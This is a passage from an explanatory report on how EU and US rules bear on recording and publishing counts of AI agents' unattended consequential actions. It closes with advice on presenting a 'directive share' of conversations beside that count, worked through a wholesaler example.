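Neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires companies to publish a count of unattended consequential actions. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the underlying records. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, will have to log events automatically, and both the providers and the organisations using the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start for these systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments now in force delayed them until 2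 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The logs will stay with the companies unless an authority asks for them. Most everyday agents, like the one that emails quotes, fall outside the high-risk category.

In the United States, two senators introduced the Workforce Transparency Act on 30 April 2026. It would let AI companies give the Labor Department aggregated data on which tasks people use AI for, where, and how that changes, according to *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Taking part would be voluntary, and agencies couldn't hold a refusal against a company. FedScoop lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters. The bill could lead more companies to provide figures like the directive share, but its summary doesn't mention actions or approvals. A June bill described by Senator Young's office (2026) would add quarterly questions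 on AI adoption to a Census Bureau business survey for ten years. The answers would show who uses AI, but not what it does unattended.

State proposals address particular harms. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill, passed by California's legislature in 2026, that would require a person to corroborate the result when an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. This would create evidence of human review, but only for that kind of decision. In November, Washington's attorney general recommended that organisations tell residents when an AI agent accesses their personal data without authorisation, according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*. These notices would provide a count of some failures, but nobody could calculate a failure rate without also knowing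 how many actions went well.

Companies in regulated industries may have to keep some of these records anyway. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the still open question of when an agent's activity becomes a record that a financial firm must retain. A firm that is unsure has a reason to log more than it needs to.

### Printing the directive share beside the count

A company that publishes both figures should state the denominator for each and avoid plotting them on the same axis, because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of actions. It should describe the directive share as "conversations in which the user handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth", not as "autonomous use" or "no human in the loop", which imply something the label doesn't record. If a new model assigns the labels, the company should label one old sample with both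 the old and new models and publish the difference, as Anthropic did in 2025.

With session identifiers, the company can also show how many unattended consequential actions came from each kind of conversation. In the wholesaler example, 30 of November's 900 sessions were scheduled runs with no conversation to label. Suppose 348 of the other 870, or 40%, were directive. A note under the 40% figure could read: "Of 1,512 unattended consequential actions this month, 1,500 came from scheduled runs, 3 from directive conversations and 9 from collaborative ones." If the directive share rose to 50% in December and the numbers in the note stayed the same, readers could see that people had changed how they asked for things but that the agents were taking no more consequential actions unattended.
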